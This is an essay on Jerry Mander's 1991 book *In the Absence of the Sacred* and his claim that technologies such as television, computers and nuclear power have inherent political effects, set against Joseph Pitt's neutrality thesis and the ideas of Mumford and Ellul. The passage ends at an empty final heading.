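# Jerry Mander's argument that technology is never neutral

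## Mander's book and the view it opposed

Philosophers use the term "neutrality thesis" for the view that a machine has no politics of its own, so praise and blame belong only to its users and what they do with it. Jerry Mander, an American advertising man who became an environmental campaigner, wrote one of the more sweeping attacks on this view in *In the Absence of the Sacred*, which Sierra Club Books published in 1991. He argued that television, computers and other large technologies have inherent social and political effects, which favour corporations, governments and armed forces over everyone else who uses them.

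Mander (1936–2023) took a degree in economics at the Wharton School and a master's in international economics at Columbia, then went into publicity and advertising in San Francisco. He became a partner in Howard Gossage's agency, where he wrote the Sierra Club's newspaper advertisements against damming the Colorado River in the Grand Canyon. In one, he asked whether the government should also flood the Sistine Chapel so tourists could get closer to the ceiling. In a 1991 profile and interview for The Sun Magazine, Catherine Ingram described his growing discomfort at writing copy for Land Rovers by day and working on environmental causes by night. By 1972 the agency had given up on combining the two and dissolved, and Mander moved into non-profit advertising. In his 1978 book, *Four Arguments for the Elimination of Television*, he argued that nobody could reform television, whoever controlled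 it. After 1991 he turned to trade policy, and in 1994 he founded the International Forum on Globalization as a counterweight to the World Trade Organization and the North American Free Trade Agreement. He directed it until 2009.

The 1991 book began as plans for two books, Mander (1993) recalled in an essay of the same title, *In the Absence of the Sacred*, in the journal *The Trumpeter*. The first was to be a sequel to the television book, covering computers, robotics, artificial intelligence, space travel, genetics and satellite communications, and the "postbiological age" of nanotechnology and robots that he expected to follow. The second was to update Dee Brown's *Bury My Heart at Wounded Knee*, a history of the American assault on the Indians. Mander admired Brown's book but thought it left readers supposing that the Indians were all gone and nothing remained to be done. He put their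 number in the United States at more than one and a half million, many still living by hunting and fishing on ancestral land. His interest went back to the mid-1960s, when a shipping company sent him to Micronesia to assess the company's effect on the islands and he advised it to leave.

He joined the two books because he thought neither subject made sense alone. Industrial societies need land, oil, coal, uranium and fish, much of it in remote places where native peoples live, so an account of what was happening to those peoples had to include the societies that wanted these resources. Likewise, a study of technological society that left out its dealings with native peoples would miss the resources it depended on. He saw one belief behind both subjects, shared by capitalists and Marxists, that industrial society is the highest stage of human evolution and may therefore sacrifice the lower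 ones. The connection is easier to see in uranium mining than in word processing, and it does not by itself show that computers favour anyone. Reviewers had already called the Indian passages in the television book naive. Kirkus Reviews' *In the Absence of the Sacred*, a 1991 notice of the new book, records his answer that the real romantics are those who expect technology to live up to its advertising. This does not fully answer the charge, since a technology can disappoint its promoters and the older way of life still be out of reach.

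### The neutrality thesis and its appeal

Mander said that in ten years he had attended dozens of conferences on the future of technology, held by government, industry and environmentalists. At every one, he said, someone argued that the problems came from how people had chosen to use their machines, and concluded, "Machines don't cause problems, people do." According to Mander, the Left shared this view with corporations, futurists and the Right. They all believed that technology has no inherent politics and no inevitable social or environmental consequences, and that what matters is who controls it; they disagreed only about who should.

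Mander argued instead that technologies have inherent consequences, effects that follow from a technology's form, whoever owns it and whatever they intend. He also said that the neutrality thesis is not itself neutral, because it serves people who benefit when the public fails to see where technology is heading. He may well have been right about that, but a belief can benefit some people and still be true, so the thesis should be considered as its defenders state it.

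The view that technology is neutral is usually explained with everyday examples. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023), a philosophical review of the debate, quotes a remark attributed to Noam Chomsky that a hammer "doesn't care" whether its owner uses it to build a house or crush a skull. It also quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry, who observed that GPS began as a way to launch nuclear missiles and now helps to deliver pizzas. *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (Miller, 2021) uses the example of a knife, which can murder an innocent person or peel an orange for a starving one.

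The argument behind these examples is that a hammer has no aims, so if the same hammer is used to build a house and to commit a murder, the difference must be explained by the people. This is sound for outcomes that differ from one use to the next, but it doesn't address effects that all the uses share. That limit is clearer in Fry's example than in Chomsky's, because GPS needs a fleet of satellites and a state to run them whether it is guiding a missile or a pizza delivery.

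Engineers of Mander's time also argued that people choose their technology. In the Gifford Lectures' *Views of Technology*, the physicist and theologian Ian Barbour counts among technology's optimists the engineer Samuel Florman, who wrote at length against its critics. Florman saw technology as something people choose through the market, not as an independent force out of control. In his account, people bought cars because cars let them go where they liked, and they left the countryside because they found it tedious and squalid, so someone who blames the car is really complaining about other people's preferences. Barbour accepted the market as a framework but replied that, where wealth is uneven, the luxuries of a few weigh more in it than the basic needs of many, and that market prices leave out much of the social and environmental costs. Even if people chose the car, it does not follow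 that they chose, or could have foreseen, all of its effects.

### Pitt's defence

Philosophers seldom defend the neutrality thesis at length, and Heyndels remarks that people mostly take it for granted. The exception is Joseph Pitt (2014), in *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill*. In *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, Costa and Andrade (2024) call his defence the best there is, though they think the thesis is false. They find three arguments in it, all of which start from Pitt's definition of a value as someone's endorsement of a state of affairs they prefer, where the endorsement moves them to act. Pitt said that he did not want to win by definition alone, and that he owed his readers a reason why artefacts cannot have values in any meaningful way.

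Pitt first argues that if artefacts embodied values, they would embody too many. Many people make decisions in producing an artefact, and each decision has values behind it. The people who use it afterwards bring their own. Pitt's example is the football stadium at his university, Virginia Tech. It means prestige to the president and a possible career to the players, while others may think it an affront to what a university is for. If the stadium embodies a value, Pitt sees no way to say which one without choosing arbitrarily.

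Pitt next asks where the values are. The political theorist Langdon Winner had argued that the planner Robert Moses built the overpasses on Long Island too low for buses, so as to keep Black New Yorkers who depended on public transport away from the beaches. Historians dispute the story, but Pitt doesn't contest it. He asks where the racism appears in the drawings, and finds only a number for the bridge's height. He finds only bricks and stones in the bridge itself. "But where are the values – do they have colors?" He argues that the intention, if it existed, was in Moses. He answers that saying the values are in the bridge but can't be detected by any inspection is only a manner of speaking.

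Pitt's third argument is that calling a gun or a highway bad lets the people who misuse it avoid blame. He returned to the subject in a chapter for Robson and Tsou's *Technology Ethics* (2023), an anthology for students. In *The Ethics of Technology*, Mirzamohammad and Taqavi summarize his later position as the view that only users give artefacts moral significance, and that without them technologies are "ethically inert".

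Costa and Andrade reply to the argument from too many values that Pitt has confused people's reasons for working on a thing with the thing's function. This seems right. A welder who took a job on a fighter jet for the wages does not make the jet stand for wages. The second argument has proved harder to answer. Miller proposes a test: an artefact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, if the function requires certain physical features, and if those features have no other reasonable justification. He gives the example of city benches divided into single seats by high bars so that homeless people cannot sleep on them. The last condition is the weak one, because a council could say, perhaps truthfully, that the bars help elderly people stand up.

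Heyndels agrees with Miller's conclusion but rejects most of his reasons. Miller had argued, for instance, that a value can be present even if someone fails to perceive it, as a blind admirer of archery might fail to recognize an excellent archer. But Pitt required only that somebody be able to detect a value, not that everybody could. Heyndels thinks Pitt made a more fundamental mistake by treating an artefact as nothing more than a physical object. A hammer can be good or faulty, and nobody can tell which from its weight and measurements alone. Even describing it as a hammer requires mentioning what it is for, which people can discover by ordinary research. Historians who argue over whether Moses meant to keep the buses out are looking for what Pitt said nobody could find.

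Pitt's version of the neutrality thesis holds that artefacts *cannot* embody moral values, so Heyndels needs only one clear counterexample to refute it, such as a bench with spikes to keep homeless people off. But refuting so strong a claim gives Mander little support. A spiked bench has one narrow purpose, and it does not follow that television or the computer has a politics. Heyndels's cases of unintended harm are closer to Mander's concerns. In one, a 2009 Hewlett-Packard camera tracked a white woman's face but not a Black man's.

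Pitt thinks that calling machines bad lets people escape blame, while Heyndels points out that developers can claim that technology is neutral to escape responsibility for what they release. Neither point settles whether technology is neutral. Heyndels denies that it is, but still holds human beings, including designers, responsible for what artefacts do, so Pitt's worry applies only to people who blame the machine alone.

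### Two claims under one name

*Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) distinguishes two readings of the thesis that technology is neutral. On the literal reading, technology is neutral because nobody can perceive a value in the object. On the looser one, technology involves values only when somebody uses it. The paper describes Pitt as "virtually alone" in the literal reading. Johnson and Verdicchio (2024) take a partly similar position in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*. They argue that nobody can embed values in AI if AI means computational artefacts, because the two are different kinds of thing, but that AI in the wider sense, as a system that includes people and institutions, is social in the same way that values are. Their view is therefore very different from the neutrality that Mander's conference speakers had in mind.

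Those speakers meant that a technology's effects depend on its use, which can mean two things. If it means that effects depend partly on use, nobody denies it, including Mander. He told Ingram in The Sun Magazine that he did not ask campaigners to stay off television, and he allowed that it might do one or two good things. "Machines don't cause problems, people do" requires the stronger claim that effects depend wholly on use, which is false if technologies have inherent consequences. Mander's argument does not require objects to have values. A drug has no values, but its side effects do not vary with the doctor's intentions. Pitt could therefore be right about bricks and blueprints even if Mander is right about television.

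### The same dispute about AI

The old slogan is now applied to artificial intelligence. *Tools don't have independent values — their values are human values* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) takes its title from a remark by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. The article interprets the remark to mean that the values of AI reflect those of the people who build and deploy it. This goes further than the conference line because it holds builders responsible as well as users.

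Luise Freese (2026) makes the case more fully in *Technology does not contain its politics*. "AI does not contain a political system," Freese writes. The same capability could give people shorter working hours and better public services, or it could leave a tiny number of companies owning the productive infrastructure while everyone else rents access. The outcome depends on who owns the technology, who can inspect it and who can refuse it. Freese clearly opposes concentrated power, and the argument is close to the one Mander heard from the Left. Mander would have objected that it shows both societies are possible, but not that they are equally easy to reach with the same technology.

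On the other side, Frank Elavsky (2025), whose doctoral research is on tools, argues in *Stop saying that AI is just a tool* that the phrase reflects too simple a view of them. Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, call it untenable to admit the harms of AI and still make room for responsible use. They say that users take criticism of the systems as an accusation against themselves, when it is aimed at problems "embedded in the systems at large", the companies behind them, and governments beholden to those companies. Mander's complaint is only about the problems in the systems themselves. Freese could agree with the criticism of companies and governments and still hold that the technology has no politics.

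## Mander's case that a technology's form decides who gains

Mander first set out his objection to the idea that technology is neutral in the introduction to his 1978 book on television, under the heading "The Illusion of Neutral Technology". If people accept an army, he wrote, they also accept generals who like fighting and winning and are good at both, because an organization for fighting and winning will promote such people. A few gentle generals may turn up, but he thought it useless to campaign for more of them. If people accept cars, they also accept paved roads, oil, and the huge institutions that find, pump and distribute the oil. They also accept a faster life and long hours sitting still with their eyes on the road.

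Mander argued that nuclear plants bring a technical, industrial and military elite, because nobody else could run them. Mass production puts a small number of people in charge of the working days of a much larger number. It also brings advertising, because somebody has to persuade the public to buy so many identical goods. In all these cases, Mander concluded, the basic form of the technology or institution determines what kind of people use it, how they use it and for what purpose.

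Some of these links are stronger than others. No household could run a nuclear reactor, but the claim about advertising looks doubtful. Mander wrote in 1978 that nobody would choose to use advertising, or succeed at it, without wishing to dominate others. Yet he had used it himself, very successfully, to keep dams out of the Grand Canyon. He also told Michael Mendizza, in *Transforming Public Values and Behavior* (1997), that most of the advertising people he knew disliked their work and stayed for the money and the way of life. If that is right, advertising does not need domineering people, and any harm it does comes about despite its makers' feelings, which supports Mander's case better than his original claim did.

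Mander began his critique of television after an episode in the summer of 1972, when he was helping traditional Hopi elders in Arizona fight a strip mine on ground sacred to them at Black Mesa. A network crew that sympathised with the elders made a four-minute report. On screen, the businessmen and officials talking about jobs and energy seemed practical to him, while the elders talking about the Great Spirit seemed tragic and a little silly. Mander decided that he could not have done better in four minutes, although he could easily have sold a car in one. He had no evidence of what other viewers thought, but the example shows what he meant by form, because in his view television favoured the mine despite the crew's good intentions.

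### Nuclear and solar power

Mander's clearest example compares two ways of producing energy. He used it in his essay "Six Grave Doubts About Computers" (Whole Earth Review, 1985) and again in *Megatechnology* (2001), a radio interview with Scott London.

He began with scale and cost. A nuclear plant is so expensive, complicated and dangerous that only a huge institution, not a group of neighbours, can build one. Its waste, by his figure, stays dangerous for 250,000 years. Future societies will have to keep up the technical skill to handle it and, as he had added in 1978, the military force to guard it, whether or not they would have chosen nuclear power. The waste would need guarding for just as long even if good people had run the plant.

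Mander told London that solar power is "inherently localizing". He said that a couple of people can put a system together, that it costs little to use, that a community can run it without connecting to the grid, and that it has no lasting ill effects. He had been more careful in 1985. He allowed then that engineers could design large central solar plants, but said that this was relatively difficult and that the technology worked more efficiently on a small scale. On that account, solar power favours small institutions but doesn't require them in the way that nuclear power requires large ones.

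The nuclear half of the comparison is strong because it rests on physical facts that don't change with the owner. The solar half is weaker because a few neighbours can install a panel but need a factory to make it, since solar cells are manufactured much as computer chips are. In the same 1985 essay, Mander traced computer chips back to the acids and solvents used in making them, but he judged solar power only by how it is used. Whether solar works best on a small scale also depends on engineering and price, so the answer can change.

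Mander ran three claims together in examples like these: every technology has inherent consequences, some technologies determine in advance who will control them, and people should refuse such technologies because nobody can reform them. He wrote that television "permits of no other controllers" than those already in power, and he thought the idea of reforming it was as absurd as the idea of reforming guns.

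Mander argues that every technology has inherent political effects, but he doesn't think they all centralize control. Solar power, on his account, spreads it among small communities. A rule in his 1991 book, reprinted in On Overgrown Path's *Assume all technology guilty until proven innocent*, separates technologies that mainly serve individuals or small communities from large ones that operate beyond a community's control. Mander calls only the large ones "the major problem of the day". He appeared on London's radio programme though he refused to appear on television, partly because radio is cheaper and much less centralized. In a later version of his rules, discussed on OpEdNews, he still prefers local solar power and small farms to nuclear power, fossil fuels and monocrops.

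A society might keep a centrally controlled technology and try to govern whoever runs it, so central control alone does not show that people should refuse the technology. To rule this out, Mander would have to show that such attempts fail. For television, his main evidence was that activists had competed for airtime since the 1960s and lost. Stephen Talbott (1995), in *On Being Responsible for Earth*, called the 1991 book profoundly important but thought Mander "crucially, tragically wrong" to reject computers outright. Talbott argued that machines embody their makers' habits of thought, such as a preference for whatever can be counted, and that people who threw out their computers but kept these habits would only build the same prison from other materials. If people can change the habits, the machines' bias is not fixed. This is a fair reply about computers, which people can program to do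 many different things, but it does not apply to nuclear waste, which stays radioactive regardless of how people think.

### Computers and the question of who benefits most

Mander admitted that computers have "the look of a decentralized instrument", since people can keep one at home and use it for their own projects. But in the 1991 book's chapter on computers, he listed seven negative points: pollution and health, employment, quantification, surveillance, acceleration, centralization and automatic warfare. The 1985 essay had a separate heading for each of these except surveillance.

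Mander thought the computer industry did not deserve its reputation for cleanliness. Silicon Valley's factories had used more than two million gallons of acids and half a million gallons of solvents in a year, and some of this had ended up in leaking dumps. He quoted a San Francisco professor of occupational medicine who put the industry's rate of work-related illness at more than three times the manufacturing average.

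On employment, Mander cited two Stanford researchers, Henry Levin and Russell Rumberger, who compared an official forecast of 150,000 new jobs for programmers with one of 1.3 million for janitors, nurse's aides and orderlies. But he also wrote that machines could free people from toil if everyone shared the gains, and that under capitalism the gains go to the machines' owners. He doesn't seem to have noticed that this makes the harm depend on ownership, which is what the neutrality thesis holds.

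Mander used the word "quantification" for what happens to knowledge when people put it into a form computers can handle. The Canadian government was giving computers to Inuit communities so they could track wildlife and argue their case against oil companies. Mander expected the Inuit to end up describing animals as the companies did, in "animal units" and "sustainable yield", and to lose the older knowledge that would not fit. He thought this had already happened to the United States Forest Service, which planned an "output" of 200 grizzly bears for the Flathead National Forest in Montana.

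Mander's points about acceleration and centralization are connected. He argued that an institution can grow only as large as its ability to communicate among its parts allows, so faster machines allow larger institutions. In the book's introduction, he wrote that computers make the largest ones possible. His example was international banks, which without computers could not follow millions of pieces of information from all over the world at once.

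Mander's worst case was automatic warfare. In 1985 American and Soviet missiles were six minutes from each other's borders. In that time somebody had to check the computer's warning, find the president and get a decision, and more than once the American warning systems had mistaken birds for missiles. Either side could remove people from the process and let its computers launch. Mander concluded that we must always consider a technology's worst possible use. That is an excellent reason to keep computers out of launch decisions, but it is much less useful as a general test. A kitchen knife would also do badly on it, so the test doesn't separate small tools from large systems, as Mander wanted to do.

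Mander's claim about who gains from a technology depends mainly on centralization. While he was writing the 1985 essay, friends repeatedly asked him how computers could be a problem when they were so useful to writers. He agreed that they were useful, but asked who benefits *most*. A small food shop can use a computer for stock, wages and taxes. A supermarket chain can also use one to compare prices between regions, coordinate shipping and analyse each employee's productivity. Mander guessed that a chain such as Safeway would gain at least twice as much as the small shop.

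Suppose that computers cut a shop's costs by 5 per cent and a rival chain's by 10. The shop saves money, but the chain can now undercut it by more than before, and the shop may eventually close. For Mander, personal benefit therefore did not settle who gains from a technology, because people can truthfully report that a machine helps them even as it weakens their position.

Mander argued that users' good intentions do not decide who gains from a technology either. At a congress in Kansas City, some of the 250 people working to break up central political power wanted to link their communities by computer and use the big institutions' own invention against them. Mander answered that while they exchanged messages about a company's behaviour in a nearby forest, the company would be moving information among thousands of its parts worldwide. It would also get the next, better computer first. He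 gave London much the same answer about the internet in 2001, and called computers "a net loss" for anyone who wanted a more equal society.

The test works well for contests, such as those between shops and chains or campaigners and companies, but less well for benefits that nobody competes over. A novelist who revises faster loses nothing when a bank does so too. Mander's "twice as much" was only a guess. A group that had no way to reach its members might gain more from its first computer than a corporation gains from its thousandth, and only evidence could show which gain is larger.

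Ingram raised a different objection in The Sun Magazine, asking Mander why environmentalists should go without computers if they get some good out of them. Mander replied that he wanted a society in which nobody had television, and that the same could be said of computers. That is consistent with his not asking campaigners to stay off television, but it leaves "who benefits most?" as a question for societies and gives little help to a person who has to decide alone.

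### The corporation as a machine

Mander treated the corporation itself as a technology. Rachel's *Corporate Behavior* quotes the 1991 book, which calls it "an autonomous technical structure" whose main function is to produce profitable new technologies. He listed eleven rules that corporations must follow, starting with profit and growth. He wrote that blaming the people inside a corporation for its behaviour is like blaming television's problems on its programmes, and that asking a corporation to behave otherwise is like asking an army to adopt pacifism.

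His examples were the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, and the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill on the coast of Alaska. By the figures he gave Ingram, the Bhopal leak killed 2,000 people and injured 200,000. Mander said that the heads of both companies were horrified at first and expressed remorse in public, and that Union Carbide's chairman promised to spend the rest of his life making amends. Both men later took their statements back and said they would fight the lawsuits. The Union Carbide chairman said he had "overreacted". Mander thought they had first spoken as human beings and then remembered that shareholders can sue managers who put anything before profit.

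The two cases fit his account, but they would also fit a simpler one in which frightened men took legal advice. The greater difficulty is that the pressure he describes comes from law, which a legislature can change, unlike a physical property such as the half-life of plutonium. Mander himself told Mendizza that a corporation exists only on paper, and that a state could rewrite its charter to keep it from moving abroad, to put workers and neighbours on its board, or to dissolve it for breaking environmental rules. "You don't have to have the profit motive," he said. He added that if California did this alone, its corporations would leave for Nevada. That makes reform hard, and it may require many states to act together, but it doesn't show that reform is impossible.

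### Television among the Dene

Mander's most detailed account of a technology changing a society comes from the Mackenzie River valley in north-western Canada. An association of Dene and Inuit women invited him there because television was reaching the valley's 22 communities and they did not like what they saw. They told him that where television had arrived, men fished on the ice less often, neighbours no longer mended nets and cooked together, and children now wanted cars in places without roads. The loss of storytelling mattered most to the women. Old people used to spend the evenings telling the children about their past and how to live in a harsh country, but now three generations sat in silence and watched *Dallas*, an American serial about a rich oil family.

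The women knew their communities far better than any visitor, and their reports deserve to be taken seriously. But they were already worried enough to invite a well-known opponent of television, and nobody had measured fishing or storytelling before and after the sets arrived. Mander told Ingram that oil companies were also moving in and that the Canadian government wanted the Dene to work in the oil fields, either of which could keep men off the ice. Mander's account of the damage also changed. When Ingram said in 1991 that television had "decimated" these cultures, he corrected her and took the invitation as a sign that the Dene could still resist. Ten years later he told London that storytelling had come to an end.

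Mander has some support from articles published by Cultural Survival, an organization that campaigns for indigenous peoples. One quotes a study which concluded that television seemed to weaken adolescents' sympathy with traditional adult roles. Another describes parents watching helplessly as mainstream programmes draw their children away from their ancestors' way of life, but adds that many indigenous peoples want their own programmes, under their own control. They prefer radio, which costs less and is closer to oral tradition, though even native radio cannot reproduce the flow of traditional storytelling.

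London told Mander he had heard that there was now an excellent Inuit version of *Sesame Street*. Mander replied that advertising people had created the original programme, which was why it used the fast, repetitive editing of commercials. London said that people presented the Inuit version as an example of native communities adapting television to their own culture. Mander called it a sign "that the native culture is being destroyed and integrated into Western culture."

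Mander seems to leave the Inuit no way of using television that he would count as a success. In his view, it destroys their culture when they watch *Dallas* and does so more thoroughly when they make their own programmes. He could reasonably say that his claim concerns the medium, so no programme can refute it, but his evidence from the Mackenzie valley was about fishing, shared work and time spent with grandparents. If children who grew up with Inuit television spoke the language better, or spent more time listening to their elders, that should count against him for the same reason that the women's reports count in his favour, but he didn't ask London whether anyone had checked for these effects.

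### Guilty until proven innocent

In his 1991 book, Mander turned all this into ten "recommended attitudes", which PHOTO/arts Magazine's *Nothing Is Sacred* (2013) reprints. He advised readers to distrust early claims for a technology, because most come from its promoters, and to ignore its first appeal, because the drawbacks emerge slowly. He wanted them to emphasize the negative to balance the praise, and to ask who benefits most and how the new machine fits in with the others. When others cite the comforts of technological life, readers should remember that the historian Lewis Mumford called such comforts "bribery". Mander also rejected the saying that nobody can put the genie back in the bottle, because he thought it made people passive.

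Mander's most demanding rule is to assume that all technology is "guilty until proven innocent", because the public usually assumes the opposite and discovers the harm only when it can no longer manage without the machine. He told Ingram in The Sun Magazine that people should work out the worst cases before a technology spreads, publicize them, debate whether to go ahead, and have the political power to say no. He did not say what would count as proof of innocence. No maker can show that a new machine will never do serious harm, so a strict application of the rule would have ruled out even solar panels. The rule would be more workable if it applied only to the large systems that Mander called the major problem, but he wrote "all technology".

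He thought the trial could take place early because makers already know most of what their machines will do. He cited a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of what people said about technologies when they were new, which found that inventors and sellers had known of most of the effects. Corporations spend heavily on predicting the uses and dangers of their products, he told London, and then tell the public only the good part. This explains why the public can be slow to learn of foreseeable drawbacks. But people at the time had to choose among all the forecasts without knowing, as a historian does, which would come true. Mander also blamed the Gulf War of 1991 on the choice of the car a century earlier, which no manufacturer would have foreseen through research. Where companies do know of a danger and hide it, a law requiring them to publish what they know would deal with the problem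 and would be much milder than presuming guilt.

Mander regarded nuclear power as the one technology whose worst case the public had seen first, at Hiroshima, before anyone promoted it as clean and cheap. People feared it from the start, but he told Ingram that many places still used it and that there was a big movement to use it more.

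## Megatechnology and the debt to Mumford and Ellul

Mander thought people rarely give up a technology they have come to distrust because other machines already depend on it. In the tenth chapter of the 1991 book, in a passage Talbott quotes, he wrote that the public usually notices problems only when a technology is "well installed in the system". By then, he argued, it has combined with others to produce another generation of machines, and separating them is nearly impossible even for a society that wants to.

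Mander called the result megatechnology. When London asked him in 2001 what the word meant, he described "a new reality where many technologies intertwine to create new technologies". He said that the computer works only in combination with many other technologies, though people talk about it as if it were a single thing.

The word "megatechnology" covers two relations between technologies that Mander often did not distinguish. One is descent. In a 2014 talk in New York, he said that every technology stands on the scaffolding of earlier inventions. The other is dependence. His example was the mobile phone, whose battery needs lithium, which he traced to mines on indigenous lands in Africa. (He may have been thinking of cobalt, since most lithium then came from Australia and Chile.) Only dependence makes a technology hard to remove. The telephone came out of work on the telegraph, but people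 could close the telegraph offices and keep their telephones.

Mander's scattered remarks on satellites, television and banking together show how technologies reinforce one another. Engineers need computers to put and keep a satellite in orbit. Mendizza remarked to Mander that satellites could now deliver television anywhere on the planet, and Mander agreed. Television brings advertising, which creates customers for the same goods in places that had never wanted them. Companies can supply those customers from several continents because they can move vast sums "by the touch of a computer key", and some of the profit pays for more satellites and better computers. Mander did not think that four or five people had planned this. He said that central control followed "quite naturally" once the parts were in place.

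Some links in this chain are stronger than others. A global bank needs computers but not television, and bankers were sending money between continents by telegraph long before either existed. Mander told Ingram in The Sun that television was "the nervous system of the technological machine", so nobody could remove it and leave everything else in place. Yet when the United States banned cigarette advertising from television in 1971, both the tobacco companies and the broadcasters carried on. The change was small, but it suggests that people can remove some parts of the system without dismantling the rest.

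Mander's own life is better evidence for his view. In 2001 he told London that he did not use a computer, but admitted that this was "a false distinction", because somebody eventually typed everything he wrote into one, and his car and the microphones they were speaking into also contained computers. By 2014 he was writing on a laptop he described as decrepit and ten years old. He added that he had written some of his better books on a manual typewriter.

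### Robots and the "postbiological age"

After discussing machines that depend on one another, the chapter turns to machines that might not need people. Mander drew on *Mind Children* (1988) by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec forecast a "postbiological" world in which robots would become so capable that "our DNA will find itself out of a job", having lost an evolutionary race. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995), he conceded that the best robots cost as much as houses and had the intelligence of insects. But he expected four generations of general-purpose robots from about 2000, each lasting roughly a decade, and machines that would surpass humanity in mind and body in about fifty years.

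Moravec welcomed this prospect. Mander saw it as the end of a sequence in which industry, having used up most of the land, would move into space and the genes of living things, then replace life altogether. In his *Trumpeter* essay, Mander complained that the advocates of robotics and nanotechnology "don't even pretend to care about the natural world", and that people had begun to equate technological evolution with evolution itself, as though they were equally inevitable. The second complaint is a good criticism of Moravec, whose "race" makes a programme of research sound like natural selection. But it is awkward for Mander, who also wrote about "technological evolution" and called its next stages inevitable.

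### Mumford's megamachine and the bribe

In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, the American historian Lewis Mumford (1964) had already described a society that works like one large machine. He argued that two kinds of technology had existed side by side since the late Stone Age. Democratic technics are small-scale methods that rely mainly on human skill and animal energy. The craftsman or farmer directs the work, even when it involves machines. These methods have limited power, but they are widespread and durable.

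Authoritarian technics began around the fourth millennium BC, when kings organized thousands of people into armies of labourers, soldiers and clerks. These armies exerted thousands of horsepower centuries before anyone harnessed a horse, and Mumford regarded them as machines with standardized, replaceable human parts.

Mumford later named this organization the megamachine. In *The Myth of the Machine (Vol. I)*, Mumford (1967) described how temples and palaces in Sumer and Egypt kept the grain surplus in central stores, and how officials invented writing to keep account of it. Whoever collected and distributed the grain could control the whole population. In *The Myth of the Machine (Vol. II)*, Mumford (1970) included astronomical timekeeping, organized conquest and monumental building among the changes of the same period. Mander's view of the computer as above all an instrument for large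 institutions resembles Mumford's account of how writing began.

The ancient megamachine often broke down because the people who made it up could disobey. Villages resisted it, and even Rome left them a good deal of self-government. Mumford thought that automation had removed this weakness by replacing people with mechanisms that have no purposes of their own. In his view, authority had also passed from the king to the system itself, and even the managers and scientists who ran it could not escape it. Mander gives a very similar account of company heads who express remorse and then take it back.

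Force could not explain why people in democracies accepted such a system, so Mumford argued that they had accepted a bargain he called a "magnificent bribe". The modern system keeps one democratic promise, that everybody should have a share of the goods. People can have food, housing, fast transport, medical care, entertainment and education in quantities that even a privileged few could hardly get before. In exchange, they must ask for nothing the system does not provide and take everything it does.

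Mander acknowledged this debt by name, but he changed the idea. In the version on On An Overgrown Path, the eighth of his ten attitudes refers to "alleged benefits" that Mumford called bribery. Mumford thought the benefits were real. He wrote that he would not belittle the system's "many admirable products", and that a self-regulating economy would make good use of them. Real Life's *The Magnificent Bribe* likewise explains that the word "bribe" acknowledges that the plenty is genuine. Mumford's version is better, because a bribe has to contain something people want. In the fuller text in PHOTO/arts Magazine, Mander tells readers to answer talk of benefits with figures on crime, suicide and drug abuse. If technology caused these problems, the figures would show that the bargain was bad, but not that people got nothing from it.

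Mander also told Ingram that a person almost cannot function without a car or a telephone. "Blackmail," which Loeb uses in the title of *From Megatechnic Bribe to Megatechnic Blackmail*, describes this better than "bribery," because someone who refuses a bribe is no worse off than before.

Mumford left more room for modern tools than Mander did. He wanted to cut the system back until it allowed human alternatives, and he thought the democratic process could redeem large areas of technology. For example, cities could give more space to walkers, and hospitals could give mothers back the initiative in childbirth. He quoted the astronaut John Glenn, who took over the controls of his spacecraft when the automatic system failed and said afterward, "Now let man take over!" Glenn was still in a spacecraft, so the example is about who controls a large machine. Mander thought that was the wrong question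 about machines of that size.

### Ellul's technique

Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and Protestant theologian, used the word "technique" to mean more than machinery. In *The Technological Society* (1954, in English 1964), he defined it as all the methods, in every field of human activity, that people have arrived at rationally and that are as efficient as the stage of development allows. This definition covers filing systems and personnel tests as well as lathes. *Technique and Control* (Elwell, 2026), a guide to Ellul's sociology, follows technique through the economy, the state and propaganda. Its last chapter, *The Technological System*, explains that technique includes both organizational practices and physical technologies.

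Ellul called technique autonomous, meaning that people adopt the most efficient methods regardless of their morals or politics. A manufacturer who stays loyal to an old way of making steel will lose to one whose method yields more steel from the same coal, and a state that keeps the old method will fall behind its rivals. Methods developed in one field also solve problems in another and create new problems that require further methods. Technique therefore grows without anyone directing it, and people need not want the overall result. For this reason, Ellul rejected the idea that people could separate a technique from its use and keep only the good uses.

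In a later book, *The Technological System* (1977), Ellul argued that the computer had joined separate techniques into a system by carrying information among them. He thought this system lacked feedback, the means to correct its own errors.

Ellul's argument is very close to Mander's idea of megatechnology, but there is little evidence that Mander took the idea from him. *Four Arguments for the Elimination of Television* (Mander, 1978) lists Ellul's *The Technological Society* and *Propaganda* in its bibliography, and nothing by Mumford. Mander therefore knew of Ellul's argument well before 1991, but the bibliography does not show what he took from it. In the acknowledgements, he wrote that Howard Gossage, his partner in advertising, had probably affected his perceptions of media more than anyone else.

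Mander may also have encountered Ellul's ideas through other people. In his 2014 talk, he credited the phrase "autonomous technology" to Langdon Winner, whose book of that name discusses Ellul at length. Glendinning remembers Mander and Winner in a circle of activists and thinkers who set out in the 1980s and 1990s to renew the Luddites' analysis of technology. Two conferences, in 1993 and 1994, took the name "Megatechnology", and according to University of Michigan's *The Environmental Semester*, Stephanie Mills edited the transcripts as *Turning Away From Technology*. The word resembles Mumford's "megamachine", but the resemblance does not prove that it was borrowed from him.

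Mander and Ellul differ most over capitalism. Ellul wrote that the machine, not capitalism, had created the modern world, and he expected socialist states to adopt the same techniques as their rivals. Mander gave the corporation a central role. In 2014 he added to his list of attitudes the view that capitalism is obsolete because it constantly needs more technology to grow. The Soviet Union built dams, missiles and nuclear power stations without private corporations, which favours Ellul's account of large engineering. But Soviet television carried very little advertising, so the corporation explains more than technique does about the consumer society Mander knew best.

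Mander offered an alternative, which neither Mumford nor Ellul did. Kirkus Reviews summarized his 1991 book as arguing that native attitudes to life and economics are the only cure for megatechnology. Mander told Ingram that traditional societies had spent centuries discussing whether to plant crops or remain nomads, and that their taboos gave them a basis for refusing things. Industrial society, he said, leaves such decisions to corporations. Ingram objected that people would call it fascist to forbid a technology before anyone had developed it. Mander agreed, but said this attitude keeps society on a path that is very hard to return from. Even if he was right, he had not explained who would set the taboos in a country whose people do not share a religion or a way of life.

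### Inevitability and refusal

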